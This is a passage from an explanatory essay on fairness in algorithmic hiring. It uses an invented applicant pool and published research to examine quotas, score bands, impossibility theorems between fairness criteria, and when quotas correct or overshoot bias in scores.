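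The main alternative is to impose the constraint during training. Standard training methods handle selection rates poorly because the rate jumps whenever someone crosses the cut-off, so developers often use a smoother substitute, such as a limit on how strongly scores may correlate with sex. This method needs group data only for the people in the training set, but it doesn't guarantee any particular number of women on a shortlist. It can also reward irrelevant traits, such as long hair in the simulation by Lipton and his co-authors.

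The comparison of the two approaches used university admissions data with artificial bias added against women. Without a constraint, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The constraint during training raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained 11,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods, mostly on US census data such as income and employment. Earlier papers had often reported that complicated methods beat separate cut-offs, but Cruz and Hardt suspected that some of those methods had started from a better model or met a looser version of the constraint. They therefore reset the cut-offs in every model to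 maximise accuracy alone, picked the most accurate model, and gave it separate cut-offs for each group. The adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness. One of the best training-time methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

Cruz and Hardt equalised error rates rather than selection rates, and did not test text such as résumés. Their result probably still applies to quotas, because the proof by Lipton and his co-authors covers selection rates directly. But that proof assumes accurate probabilities, which an employer with little data on one group may not have.

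Another approach scores everyone with the same formula but chooses the formula to meet the quotas. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, gives the example of a college that weights school grades and a test score equally. Its top 500 applicants include 150 women and 30 Black applicants, but it wants at least 200 and 50. An algorithm searches for weights close to the original ones that meet both minimums. Changing the weights to 54% for grades and 46% for the test might be enough, or the college might need 60% and 40%. If no acceptable weights meet both minimums, the algorithm reports failure.

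This avoids openly applying different standards to different groups, which Cai sees as a legal advantage. But the college still chooses the weights to produce particular numbers, so the quota is hidden in the formula. Changing the weights can also change the ranking within each group, so a woman with average grades and an excellent test score could lose her place because of a quota for women.

### Score bands and partial orders

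With score bands, the employer chooses among the people in a band by lottery or with a tie-break preference. It needs to know roughly how accurate the scores are, and needs group data only if it uses the preference. Nobody loses a place to someone from a lower band, which matters for the legality of such preferences, especially in Europe.

The method does not guarantee a group any particular number of places, because its effect depends on where the last place falls. In the invented pool, a preference for women adds no women when there are 20 places. With 30 places, 10 are left for the 40 people in band B, and the preference gives them to 8 women and 2 men. The full list then has 12 women and 18 men, which happens to match women's share of the applicants.

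Fixed bands also create arbitrary boundaries. If one band runs from 70 to 79 and the next from 80 to 89, the employer treats scores of 80 and 89 as equal but 79 and 80 as different. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) avoids this with a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of people unranked. Each applicant gets a range of plausible scores, and one applicant ranks above another only if the first applicant's whole range is higher than the second's.

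In one example from Desai and his co-authors, three candidates with scores of 82, 68 and 67 compete for two interviews, and the scores are accurate to within 3 points. The first candidate clearly deserves an interview. The ranges for the other two, 65 to 71 and 64 to 70, overlap almost completely, yet an employer that always went by the score would always choose the candidate with 68. They suggest that the employer gather more evidence, perhaps through another interview, or choose at random.

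Leaving two people unranked is different from treating them as equal. Suppose three candidates have score ranges of 60 to 70, 66 to 76 and 72 to 82. The middle range overlaps both of the others, but the candidate with the highest range is still clearly better than the one with the lowest. Putting all three in a single band would hide that difference.

The ranges can also vary in width. Desai and colleagues imagine a gay applicant, Max, who scores 85 but has a range of 80 to 90 because the training data contained few people like him. Adam scores 86 with a range of 85 to 87, so his one-point lead is not enough to rank him above Max. Trisha's range is 92 to 95, which puts her above both. If the employer has two measures, such as experience and grades, one applicant must be clearly better on both to rank higher. If it prefers to combine them but is unsure how to weight them, it can rank one person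 above another only when that person scores higher under every reasonable weighting.

An employer using this method first examines its past hiring data for errors and differences between groups, and sets the ranges based on what it finds. It then gives priority to applicants whom nobody outranks, and draws lots when the ranking doesn't determine whom to choose. Salem and colleagues also advise recording the justification for each step.

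They offer this as an alternative to quotas, and it doesn't guarantee how many people from each group will get in. A wide range can also hurt an applicant. Max's range also overlaps with that of someone at 82 to 84, so Max could lose a draw to a person he outscored. Wide ranges therefore improve the chances of people just below the cut-off by reducing the chances of people just above it.

Score ranges are also a poor remedy for a consistent error. If a model marks every woman down by 10 points, a range of 3 points either side of a woman's score will not include the score she should have received. Salem and his co-authors allow employers to adjust the scores before drawing the ranges, but that requires a good estimate of the bias.

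### Applicants who belong to more than one group

Suppose that 10 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women in the invented pool are Black, and the employer wants at least 8 women and 4 Black people on its list of 20. A list of 4 Black men, 8 non-Black men and 8 non-Black women meets both quotas but includes no Black women. One solution, which Cai describes, is to treat Black women as an additional group with its own minimum. A minimum proportional to their share of the applicants would be 2 of the 20 places.

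LinkedIn's method instead divides applicants into cells, one for each combination of characteristics. Two sexes and two racial categories make four cells, which is already more than the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to handle. Three gender categories and three age groups make nine. Rounding also disadvantages small cells. A cell with 4% of the applicants is due 0.8 of a place in a list of 20, which LinkedIn's rule rounds down to zero. The cell is not guaranteed a place until the list reaches 25.

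If the employer keeps overlapping groups, one person can count towards several quotas, which makes a suitable list harder to find. Cai shows that ties at the cut-off can make the problem very difficult. In the extreme case, all applicants have the same score and the list must include someone from every group. Deciding whether 20 people are enough is then a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

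Most employers will not face this difficulty, because they are likely to have only a few groups. Two applicants with the same score and the same combination of groups are interchangeable for the quotas, so the software only has to determine how many to take from each combination. Two overlapping groups produce 4 combinations and five produce 32. When the list is short and the number of groups is small and fixed, Cai's algorithm takes time roughly proportional to the number of applicants to check whether some way of breaking the ties meets every quota.

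### Missing and guessed group data

All the methods that guarantee a number of candidates from a group depend on correct group data, which employers often lack. In the study of 4.2 million applications, only about 40% of applicants had stated their race. Some employers may be tempted to guess, for example by inferring sex from first names. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) addresses ranking when group data contains errors.

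Even fairly accurate guesses about candidates' sex can weaken a quota considerably. Suppose software guesses the sex of everyone in the invented pool and mislabels 10% of the men and 10% of the women in each band. If it then fills 8 places with people labelled as women and 12 with people labelled as men, the list will contain only about 6 women on average. Most of the shortfall comes from men mislabelled as women, who are well placed to win the reserved places because men are more common in the top bands.

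Missing data can have the opposite effect. Suppose only 40% of the women in each band state their sex, and the employer reserves 8 places for them while treating everyone else as men. Only about 5 of these women are in bands A and B, so the employer has to take about 3 from band C. Some women who did not state their sex also win open places. On average the list has between 9 and 10 women, more than the employer intended, but the expected number of qualified people falls from 14 to 12.6 because the employer passes over stronger women who did not state their sex.

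A partial order can work without group data. Desai and colleagues suggest grouping similar applicants into clusters and estimating how inaccurate the scores are for each cluster. But the clusters may not correspond to sex, race or any other protected characteristic, so the employer cannot be sure the group it is worried about will benefit.

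## Which fairness criteria a quota can and cannot satisfy

An employer with complete group data can put as many women on a shortlist as it chooses, but no number makes the list fair by every common measure. For the invented pool, the table compares the score-only list, which has 4 women, with lists that have 7 and 8. Each list takes the highest scorers of each sex, and each pair of percentages gives the figure for men first.

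| Measure (men / women) | 4 women | 7 women | 8 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all applicants | 26.7% / 10.0% | 21.7% / 17.5% | 20.0% / 20.0% |
| Selection rate, qualified applicants | 38.7% / 21.4% | 31.5% / 32.1% | 29.0% / 35.7% |
| Selection rate, unqualified applicants | 13.8% / 3.8% | 11.2% / 9.6% | 10.3% / 11.5% |
| Share of the shortlist who are qualified | 75% / 75% | 75% / 64.3% | 75% / 62.5% |
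| Expected number qualified, both sexes | 15 | 14.25 | 14 |

Demographic parity requires equal figures across groups in the first row, equal opportunity in the second, and predictive parity in the fourth. The third row gives the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified applicants whom the employer selects.

The list with 4 women satisfies only predictive parity, and the list with 8 satisfies only demographic parity. The list with 7 satisfies none of the four criteria exactly, but it comes close on the second and third rows. Seven is also the smallest number of women that passes the four-fifths rule, but this overlap is a coincidence, because the rule does not depend on who is qualified. If 20 more women with no chance of being qualified applied, the rule would require 9 women, while equal opportunity would still require about 7.

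If the 20 shortlist places could be divided into fractions, predictive parity would hold with 4 women, equal opportunity with 6.9, equal false positive rates with 7.6 and demographic parity with 8. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how psychologists considered much the same choices half a century ago, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 brought school and employment tests under scrutiny. Nancy Cole proposed the equivalent of equal opportunity in 1973. Robert Thorndike had earlier proposed that the ratio of people selected to people qualified should be the same for each group. That would give women 6.2 of the 20 places, the same as a quota based on their share of qualified applicants.

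### Equal selection rates against equal error rates

Some of these conflicts follow from a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the selection rate among its qualified members, and *f* its false positive rate. The group's overall selection rate is then

s = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose that *t* and *f* are the same for men and women. Subtracting the women's equation from the men's gives

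s(men) − s(women) = [p(men) − p(women)] × (t − f).

The selection rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or *t* equals *f*. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach this result in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. If *t* equals *f*, qualified people are no more likely to get a place than unqualified people, so the selection is no better than a random draw at finding qualified people.

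Better prediction does not remove this conflict. If an algorithm selected every qualified applicant and nobody else, *t* would be 100% and *f* would be zero, but the gap in selection rates would still equal the gap in base rates, which is 16.7 percentage points in the invented pool.

An employer can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity if it lets false positive rates differ between groups. In an example from Bargh and colleagues, a bank approves 30% of experienced workers and 30% of young workers for a mortgage, and in each group it approves 70% of those who would repay. But a smaller share of the young workers would repay, so the bank approves 25.6% of the young workers who would not repay, compared with 10% of the experienced workers who would not.

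Choosing the best people from each group may make this combination impossible. With 12 men and 8 women on the shortlist, 35.7% of qualified women are selected, compared with 29% of qualified men. The employer could lower the women's rate to 28.6% by taking all 8 women from band B and rejecting the 4 in band A. This would almost satisfy both criteria, but it would be absurd to replace stronger women with weaker ones when nobody else benefits.

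### Equal selection rates against a common cut-off

A second piece of algebra explains why a calibrated score with one cut-off for everyone tends to produce unequal selection rates. When a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. In the invented pool, everyone has at least a 25% chance of being qualified, people in band B or above have another 25 points, and people in band A have 25 points more. Therefore

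base rate = 25% + ¼ × (share in A or B) + ¼ × (share in A).

The two shares are the selection rates that would result from a cut-off at band B and a cut-off at band A. They are 80% and 26.7% for men, and 30% and 10% for women. Subtracting one group from the other gives

gap in base rates = ¼ × (gap in selection rates at B + gap at A),

or 16.7 = ¼ × (50 + 16.7). If the base rates differ, the two gaps on the right cannot both be zero. The same argument works for a score with any number of levels.

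A single cut-off can produce equal rates by chance. But an employer that wants equal rates regardless of how many places it has to fill must use a separate cut-off for each group or give up calibration.

### The impossibility theorems

Two better-known theorems came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk for both groups.

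Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions, here put in terms of hiring:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that each applicant's record shows with certainty whether that person is qualified. Equal base rates do not guarantee that all three hold. With equal base rates, giving everyone the same score would satisfy them, but a more useful score might not.

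The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of unqualified people and *y* the average score of qualified people, and suppose that both are the same for men and women. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p.

Each group has its own version of this equation. If the base rates differ, both equations hold only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the invented pool, the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, and the scores fail the second and third conditions. The average score is 57.3% for qualified men and 42.9% for qualified women, compared with 45.7% for unqualified men and 30.8% for unqualified women.

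Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered decisions instead of scores. If *v* is the share of the selected people who are qualified, then for each group

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If *v* is the same for both groups but the base rates differ, *t* and *f* cannot both be the same, so predictive parity is incompatible with equal error rates. The usual exceptions are again equal base rates and perfect prediction. The formula also allows both criteria to hold when everyone selected is qualified, because *f* is then zero for both groups and *t* can be equal even if the employer misses many qualified people.

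Chouldechova's theorem is more relevant to a quota, because a quota changes decisions and leaves the scores alone. The score-only list satisfies predictive parity, since 75% of the selected men and 75% of the selected women are qualified, so the error rates have to differ. A quota of 7 breaks predictive parity but brings the error rates close together. The theorem does not cover equal selection rates, the usual aim of a quota. Kleinberg et al. discuss these in a separate remark, and Chouldechova sets them aside as a poor fit for criminal justice, though well suited to employment.

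*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) brings together the three conflicts that arise when base rates differ. A score that has the same distribution in both groups and equal error rates at every cut-off carries no information about who is qualified. Only a perfect score can have equal error rates and the same meaning in both groups. No score, even a perfect one, can have both the same distribution and the same meaning in both groups.

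In 1971, the psychologist Richard Darlington proved a similar conflict between two older definitions of test fairness, with much the same exceptions. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, he responded by asking what balance an institution wanted between accuracy and cultural aims, instead of looking for a neutral definition of fairness. The theorems show that an employer usually has to give up at least one criterion, but they do not determine which one it should be.

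### How large the conflict is in practice

The theorems in their basic form concern exact equality, which few employers need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which their three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But the departures that "nearly" allows can be sizeable.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a formula for the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates. The sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger of the gaps in *t* and *f* must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*), using either group's *t* and *f*. For the list with 8 women, the minimum is 4 percentage points and the actual sum is 6.7. For the list with 7, the minimum is 3.8 and the actual sum is 5.8.

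These minimums are low because the pool has about 45 qualified people for 20 places. Even a good algorithm must reject most of them, which keeps *t* low. If the employer could identify and hire every qualified person, the minimum would rise to 16.7 points.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates. They allowed each measure to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups and found many combinations that met these limits when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then searched five real datasets for selections that met such limits and in which 30% of the people selected were chosen wrongly. In New York commuting data, where base rates differed by up to 20.6 points between racial groups, such selections existed when between 5% and 55% of people were selected. None existed for a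 German exam in Ukraine, where base rates differed by 18.4 points between rural and urban pupils. Selecting fewer people often helped, because a well-calibrated model makes fewer mistakes at the top of its ranking.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the search used the true outcomes, which an employer doesn't have when it makes a shortlist. The search showed that a suitable selection exists, but it didn't show that a model could find it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites further tests on 18 real datasets, in which many models were approximately fair by several supposedly incompatible measures. It argues that the theorems often overstate how much these measures conflict in practice.

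An employer can also meet a tolerance by making a worse selection. The list with 7 women has nearly equal error rates, but the share of selected people who are qualified differs by 10.7 points. Replacing 3 of the men from band A with 3 men from band B would bring all three gaps below 5 points, but no woman would gain, and the expected number of qualified people would drop from 14.25 to 13.5. Bell and colleagues excluded selections that reduced accuracy in this way, and an employer that adopts a tolerance should do the same.

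*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. It shows that predictive parity and equal error rates can hold together if people change their behaviour in response to the selection rule, even when the groups face quite different costs. A national rule might change who trains for a profession, but one employer's shortlist probably won't, because its applicants have already had their education and most of their experience.

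### The scores stay calibrated

A quota applied after scoring changes the decision rule by lowering the cut-off for women. It does not change any score, so it does not make the algorithm less accurate, though people sometimes describe it that way. A woman in band B has a 50% chance of being qualified both before and after the employer adopts the quota.

If the employer instead enforced the quota by adding points to women's scores, moving all the women in band B up to band A, the score would no longer be calibrated. Band A would mean a 75% chance of being qualified for a man but only 58.3% for a woman, so anyone who used the score later would have a reason to read it differently for men and women.

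Leaving the scores alone also lets an employer keep one kind of fairness in the score and seek another in the decision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) with working out when a calibrated score can support decisions with equal error rates. The list with 7 women comes close to equal error rates.

A shortlist without scores can still mislead the manager who makes the final decision. On the list with 8 women, 62.5% of the women and 75% of the men are likely to be qualified. A manager who knew about the quota might discount all the women, including the 4 from band A, who are as likely to be qualified as any man on the list. Showing the bands would prevent that, but it would also single out the 4 women from band B.

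### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

With 20 places, 60 men and 40 women, the selection rates must satisfy

60 × s(men) + 40 × s(women) = 20.

Raising the women's rate by 3 points therefore lowers the men's by 2. Each time a woman from band B replaces a man from band A, the selection rate for qualified women also rises by 3.6 points and the rate for qualified men falls by 2.4. The employer cannot reach equal opportunity without lowering the rate for qualified men.

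It could do so if the number of places were flexible. Suppose it kept all 16 men from band A and took 9 women, 4 from band A and 5 from band B. The selection rate among qualified women would be 39.3%, just above the men's 38.7%, and no man would lose a place, though the men would face more competition at the next stage. The list would have 25 people, so the burden would fall mainly on the employer, which would have to hold five more interviews. Extra places are much harder to create when the decision is a job offer.

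Limited places can also change which criterion is stricter. In the main example, equal opportunity calls for fewer women than demographic parity. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) show in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that this order can reverse when an algorithm knows less about one group. For example, two groups might each have 50 people, 25 of them qualified. The algorithm identifies every qualified person in the first group but gives everyone in the second a 50% chance of being qualified. If 20 places are filled by score alone, they all go to qualified people in the first group. Demographic parity gives each group 10 places, for an expected total of 15 qualified people. Equal opportunity gives the second group about 13 places and lowers the expected total to about 13.

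An employer that adopted equal opportunity here would give two-thirds of its places to the group it knew least about. The loss can be much worse in extreme cases. Bachmat and Livni Navon therefore suggest counting only the qualified people in each group whom the employer could have hired if it had given that group every place. That count is 20 for the first group and 10 for the second, so if the employer gave each group 10 places, it would hire half of the people counted in each.

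### Similar people, different results

All the measures so far compare groups, but a rejected applicant is more likely to compare themselves with another person. On the list with 8 women, a woman in band B has a 50% chance of a place and a man in the same band has no chance. This fits Robert Guion's 1966 definition of unfair discrimination, in which people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of getting it.

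*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned the idea into a mathematical condition, now known as individual fairness. The condition uses a distance from 0 to 1 to measure how different any two people are for the task. For a yes-or-no decision, their chances of selection may differ by no more than that distance. If the distance is the difference in their chances of being qualified, two people in the same band must have the same chance of a place. The quota violates this requirement.

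The score-only list violates the condition too. It selects everyone in band A and nobody in band B, although the two bands are only 0.25 apart. The best list that meets the condition comes from a lottery in which people in band A have a 50% chance, people in band B 25%, and people in band C none. On average it selects 16 men and 4 women, like the score-only list, but only 12.5 of the 20 are expected to be qualified. Few employers would accept such a lottery, and opponents of quotas rarely ask for one.

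Their objection usually rests on the simpler principle that nobody should lose a place to someone less qualified. The score-only list satisfies this principle as far as the scores can show, but the quota does not.

Dwork and her co-authors raised a related worry that a company could satisfy demographic parity by deliberately choosing unsuitable members of a group, perhaps to create evidence that the group performs badly. A quota that takes the highest scorers within each group avoids that abuse. Dwork and her co-authors also proposed a form of "fair affirmative action" that imposes equal selection rates while treating similar people as similarly as it can. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) considers a looser form of individual fairness that permits adjustments for group membership.

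Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, replies that someone has to decide what makes two people similar. If two applicants have the same exam result but one took the exam in a second language, treating them as equals ignores a relevant difference. A college that thinks disadvantage lowers one group's admissions test scores by 100 points could treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from another. The college would then be adjusting for group membership to achieve individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues explicitly allow.

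This reply is strongest when the score is in doubt. If a woman's score is too low because of the label bias that Fabris and colleagues describe, an employer cannot use it to prove that she is less qualified than the man whose place she took, because the score's accuracy is what is in dispute. But doubt alone does not show that the score is wrong, or by how much, and the size of the error determines whether a given quota corrects it or goes too far.

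The scores in the invented pool are accurate by assumption, so defending the quota there requires a different argument. Binns offers one from egalitarian philosophy, that people should not be disadvantaged by circumstances outside their control. On this view, the woman in band B is less likely to be qualified today, but she should not lose the place if that is because earlier discrimination kept her from gaining experience. Someone who thinks hiring should depend only on who can do the job now will reject this argument, even if they accept every figure in the table.

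The man in band A can fairly complain that he did not cause her disadvantage, but not that the quota alone denied him an individual assessment, because the score did not give him one either. Binns points out that a model treats everyone with the same data alike, based on how similar people performed in the past. One in four people in band A is not qualified, and the score does not show whether he is one of them.

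## When a quota corrects bias and when it overshoots

A quota gets an employer better people only if the scores underrate the group it favours so much that the people it adds are more likely to be qualified than those they replace. In the invented pool, the quota of 8 women replaces 4 men from band A with 4 women from band B. If the scores are right, each of these men has a 75% chance of being qualified and each of the women has a 50% chance, so the expected number of qualified people on the list falls from 15 to 14. If women in band B really have a 75% chance, the expected number stays at 15. If they have a 90% chance, it rises to 15.6.

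The table extends this to other quotas. It assumes that the scores are wrong only for women in band B and that the employer still takes women in order of score.

| True chance for women in band B | 4 women | 8 women | 12 women | 16 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (scores are right) | 15 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| 75% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 90% | 15 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 14.2 |

At 90%, a quota of 12 does best because it brings in all 8 of the underrated women. A quota of 16 does worse than no quota, even though the bias is real, because its last 4 places go to women in band C, whose low scores are accurate.

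The pattern of the bias matters as well as its size. Suppose the employer's records miss the same fraction of qualified women in every band. That fraction can't be more than a quarter, because at a quarter every woman in band A is already qualified. Even then, women in band B would have a 67% chance of being qualified, compared with 75% for the men they replace, and the quota of 8 would reduce the expected number of qualified hires by a third of a person. For the quota to increase that number, the records have to miss a larger fraction of qualified women in band B than in band A. That could happen if managers recognise outstanding women but underrate good ones.

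### One reserved place

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, asked when the Rooney Rule gives a committee better finalists. The rule here requires at least one finalist to be a woman. In their model, men's and women's potential follows the same distribution. The committee sees each man's potential correctly but divides each woman's by a number β greater than 1, then picks the few candidates it ranks highest. If they already include a woman, the rule changes nothing. Otherwise, the committee must replace its lowest-ranked male finalist with the highest-ranked woman. The rule helps if, in the cases where it forces this swap, the woman's potential is higher on average than the man's.

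They mostly assume that potential follows a power law, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, as with scientists' citations or artists' sales. The chance that someone's potential exceeds *t* is *t* to the power −(1 + δ), so the top few stand out more when δ is small.

The easiest case is a committee so biased that it ranks every man above every woman. With two finalists and no rule, it picks the two best men. If δ is 1, the second-best man has on average half the potential of the best. In a large pool with 40 women for every 60 men, the best woman has on average 82% of the potential of the best man, so swapping her in is a clear gain. In general, the rule helps such a committee if

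a > (δ / (1 + δ))^(1 + δ),

where *a* is the number of women per man. With δ at 1, there must be more than one woman for every four men. The right-hand side never rises above about 0.37, so a pool with 40 women to 60 men passes whatever δ is.

With milder bias, the committee's preference for the man is some evidence that he is better. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the rule raises average potential only when β is above some threshold. With 40 women for every 60 men, two finalists and δ at 1, their formula gives a threshold of about 2.25, so the rule helps only if the committee sees less than half of each woman's potential. With four finalists, the threshold drops to about 1.4. A longer shortlist makes the rule safer partly because the man who loses his place is weaker.

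Although the swaps improve hires on average, many individual swaps are bad. In the same pool with two finalists, even the committee that ranks every man first would get a better person from the swap only 64% of the time.

If there is a ceiling on how good anyone can be, the rule is worthwhile at lower levels of bias. A large pool then has many people near the ceiling, so a small bias is enough to shut out every woman, and the second-best man is barely better than several others. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, with two finalists and equal numbers of men and women, the rule helps in any large enough pool, provided the bias keeps even the best woman's score clearly below the ceiling.

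### A minimum at every depth of a ranking

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extends this model from one reserved place to a minimum share of women at every point in a ranked list, much like LinkedIn's minimums. It still assumes that both groups have the same distribution of true quality and that bias shrinks every woman's score by the same factor.

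Bias of this kind doesn't change how the women rank against each other, so the employer only has to work out how many women belong in each stretch of the list. If talent is distributed the same way among men and women, the best *k* people will on average include women in proportion to their share of the pool, whatever that distribution is. Celis and her co-authors prove that, when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a proportional minimum for women recovers nearly all the lost quality on a long list, whatever the size of the bias. For 60 men, 40 women and 20 places, their formulas give an average quality of about 0.90 with the minimum. Without it, if bias halves the women's scores, the employer selects only men and the average is about 0.83.

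An employer could instead scale the women's scores back up, but it would need to know the size of the bias. An openly hostile interviewer could also defeat any scaling by giving women even lower scores. Reserving a fixed number of places for women avoids both problems, although a hostile manager can still interview them and hire none.

Celis and colleagues also used real scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which about 287,000 men and 98,000 women took. Men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2. In one simulation, they assumed that unequal schooling made the exam understate women's ability, and they raised the women's scores until the two averages matched. They then filled 10,000 places. Selection on the original scores gave women about 10% of the places. Guaranteeing women a minimum share of between 11% and 19.4% improved the average true quality of the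 students admitted, and a 15% minimum improved it most.

A quota matching women's share of the candidates, about 25%, would have overshot, even though the researchers had built a bias against women into the simulation. This is probably because women's scores were less spread out than men's, which left fewer women at the very top even after the averages matched. When the spread of scores differs in this way, two groups' fair shares of a very selective list can differ even if they are equally good on average.

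In reality, the institutes add seats for women instead of taking seats from men. Since 2018 they have added enough to bring women to at least 14% of each course. In the simulation, extra seats lowered average student quality, because each one goes to someone near the cut-off and displaces nobody.

### Scores that are noisier for one group

Scores can distort a selection even if they don't underrate either group on average. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same bell-shaped distribution of talent, with a standard deviation of 1. An employer measures one group's talent exactly, but its scores for the other group include random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If it selects the top 20% of all applicants on raw scores, it takes 24% of the noisily measured group and 16% of the other. The average talent of those selected is 1.16 standard deviations above that of all applicants.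 If the employer instead selects the top 20% of each group, this rises to 1.19.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* proves that, in this setting, selecting candidates at equal rates from each group always works better than selecting them by raw score when the employer makes its final choice in one step. The four-fifths rule never does worse than raw scores, but it improves on them less than equal rates do.

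A well-informed employer can do better still by pulling every noisy score halfway towards the average. It would then take 16% of the noisily measured group and 24% of the other, which raises the figure to 1.21. If the employer already does this, a quota that equalises the two selection rates makes the selection worse.

This result weakens the case for a quota on the grounds that employers know less about women. If an employer uses raw scores that are noisier for women, equal selection rates would give women fewer places whenever places are scarce. A quota in women's favour can improve quality here only if their scores are less noisy than men's, or if the employer has adjusted their scores too far towards the average.

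The gain is also less certain for a shortlist. Suppose interviews reveal each person's true quality, and the employer hires the best. Equal rates on the shortlist improve the hires if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of jobs or covers most of the applicants. For lengths in between, equal rates can make the hires worse, though the possible loss is much smaller than the gains elsewhere. This is probably because a candidate with an uncertain score is worth interviewing, since the employer can reject her if she turns out to be weak.

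### Training a model on biased records

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked whether an employer with only biased records could use a fairness constraint during training to find the model it would have found with accurate records. In their setting, this best model selects the same share of men and women, and is wrong at random about the same fraction η of each sex. The records for men are accurate, but some qualified women may be missing from the data or labelled as unqualified.

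Without a constraint, a moderate bias in the records can greatly change whom a model selects. Suppose two-thirds of the women whom the best model would select are qualified. If the records mislabel more than a quarter of those qualified women as unqualified, most of the women in this group will look unqualified, and the model that fits the records best will reject every woman.

Equal opportunity can prevent this because random mislabelling doesn't change the selection rate among people recorded as qualified. Suppose the best model selects 80 of 100 qualified women. If a random half of the 100 are recorded as unqualified, the model selects about 40 of the remaining 50. The rate is still about 80%, the same as for men, so the best model passes the test even on bad data. A model that rejected every woman would have to reject every qualified man too, and each of those men would count as an error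 because the men's records are accurate.

The constraint leads to the best model if the men's records carry enough weight. When mislabelling is the only problem, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where *r* is the women's share of the data and ν is the fraction of qualified women whom the records mislabel. With women as 40% of the data and a best model that is wrong a quarter of the time, this holds until the records mislabel 83% of qualified women.

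A quota imposes equal selection rates rather than equal opportunity, and Blum and Stangl conclude that equal selection rates don't recover the best model. In their example, half of the qualified women are missing from the data. If half of all women are qualified, only a third of those left in the data are. A model that must select half of them, to match the rate for men, has to select some unqualified women.

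Mislabelling does not cause a similar failure, although they say it does. It removes nobody from the data, so the best model still selects the same share of each sex. The algebra gives the same condition as for equal opportunity. The table shows the corrected results, where "yes" means that the constraint recovers the best model when conditions like the one above hold.

| Method used in training | Qualified women missing | Qualified women mislabelled | Both |
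|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal error rates | Yes | No | No |
| Extra weight for women recorded as qualified | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal selection rates | No | Yes | No |

The failure with missing women also comes from applying the constraint to the training data. An employer that applies a quota to its actual applicants avoids this problem, unless qualified women are missing from the applicant pool too. So quotas do rather better in this model than Blum and Stangl suggest.

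*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data. Equal opportunity can recover the best available model, provided that model is itself fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions.

### What the data cannot show

These gains all depend on the assumption that the groups are equally good to begin with. If they are, any gap in the scores must come from bias or noise, and a quota that closes the gap is likely to help. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend the assumption as the natural first case to study, and argue that in many settings the real differences between groups seem small compared with the effects of bias. Blum and Stangl accept that it may be unrealistic in some settings. Where it is wrong, the same quota can overshoot, and the employer may not be able to detect the mistake from its own records.

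In the invented pool, the records imply 14 qualified women out of 40. If women were qualified as often as men, there would be 20 or 21, so the records are equally consistent with six or seven hidden qualified women and with none. An employer that knew the hidden women existed would also need to know which bands they were in to tell whether the quota would help. If four of them were in band B, everyone in that band would be qualified, and the quota of 8 would raise the expected number of qualified people selected from 15 to 16. If they were all in band C, the quota would still lower that number by one, because it takes nobody from band C.

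Kleinberg and Raghavan offer a way to estimate the bias from past hires. If a committee made *m* hires and *N* of them were women, the best estimate is

β = [(m/N − 1) × a]^(1/(1 + δ)),

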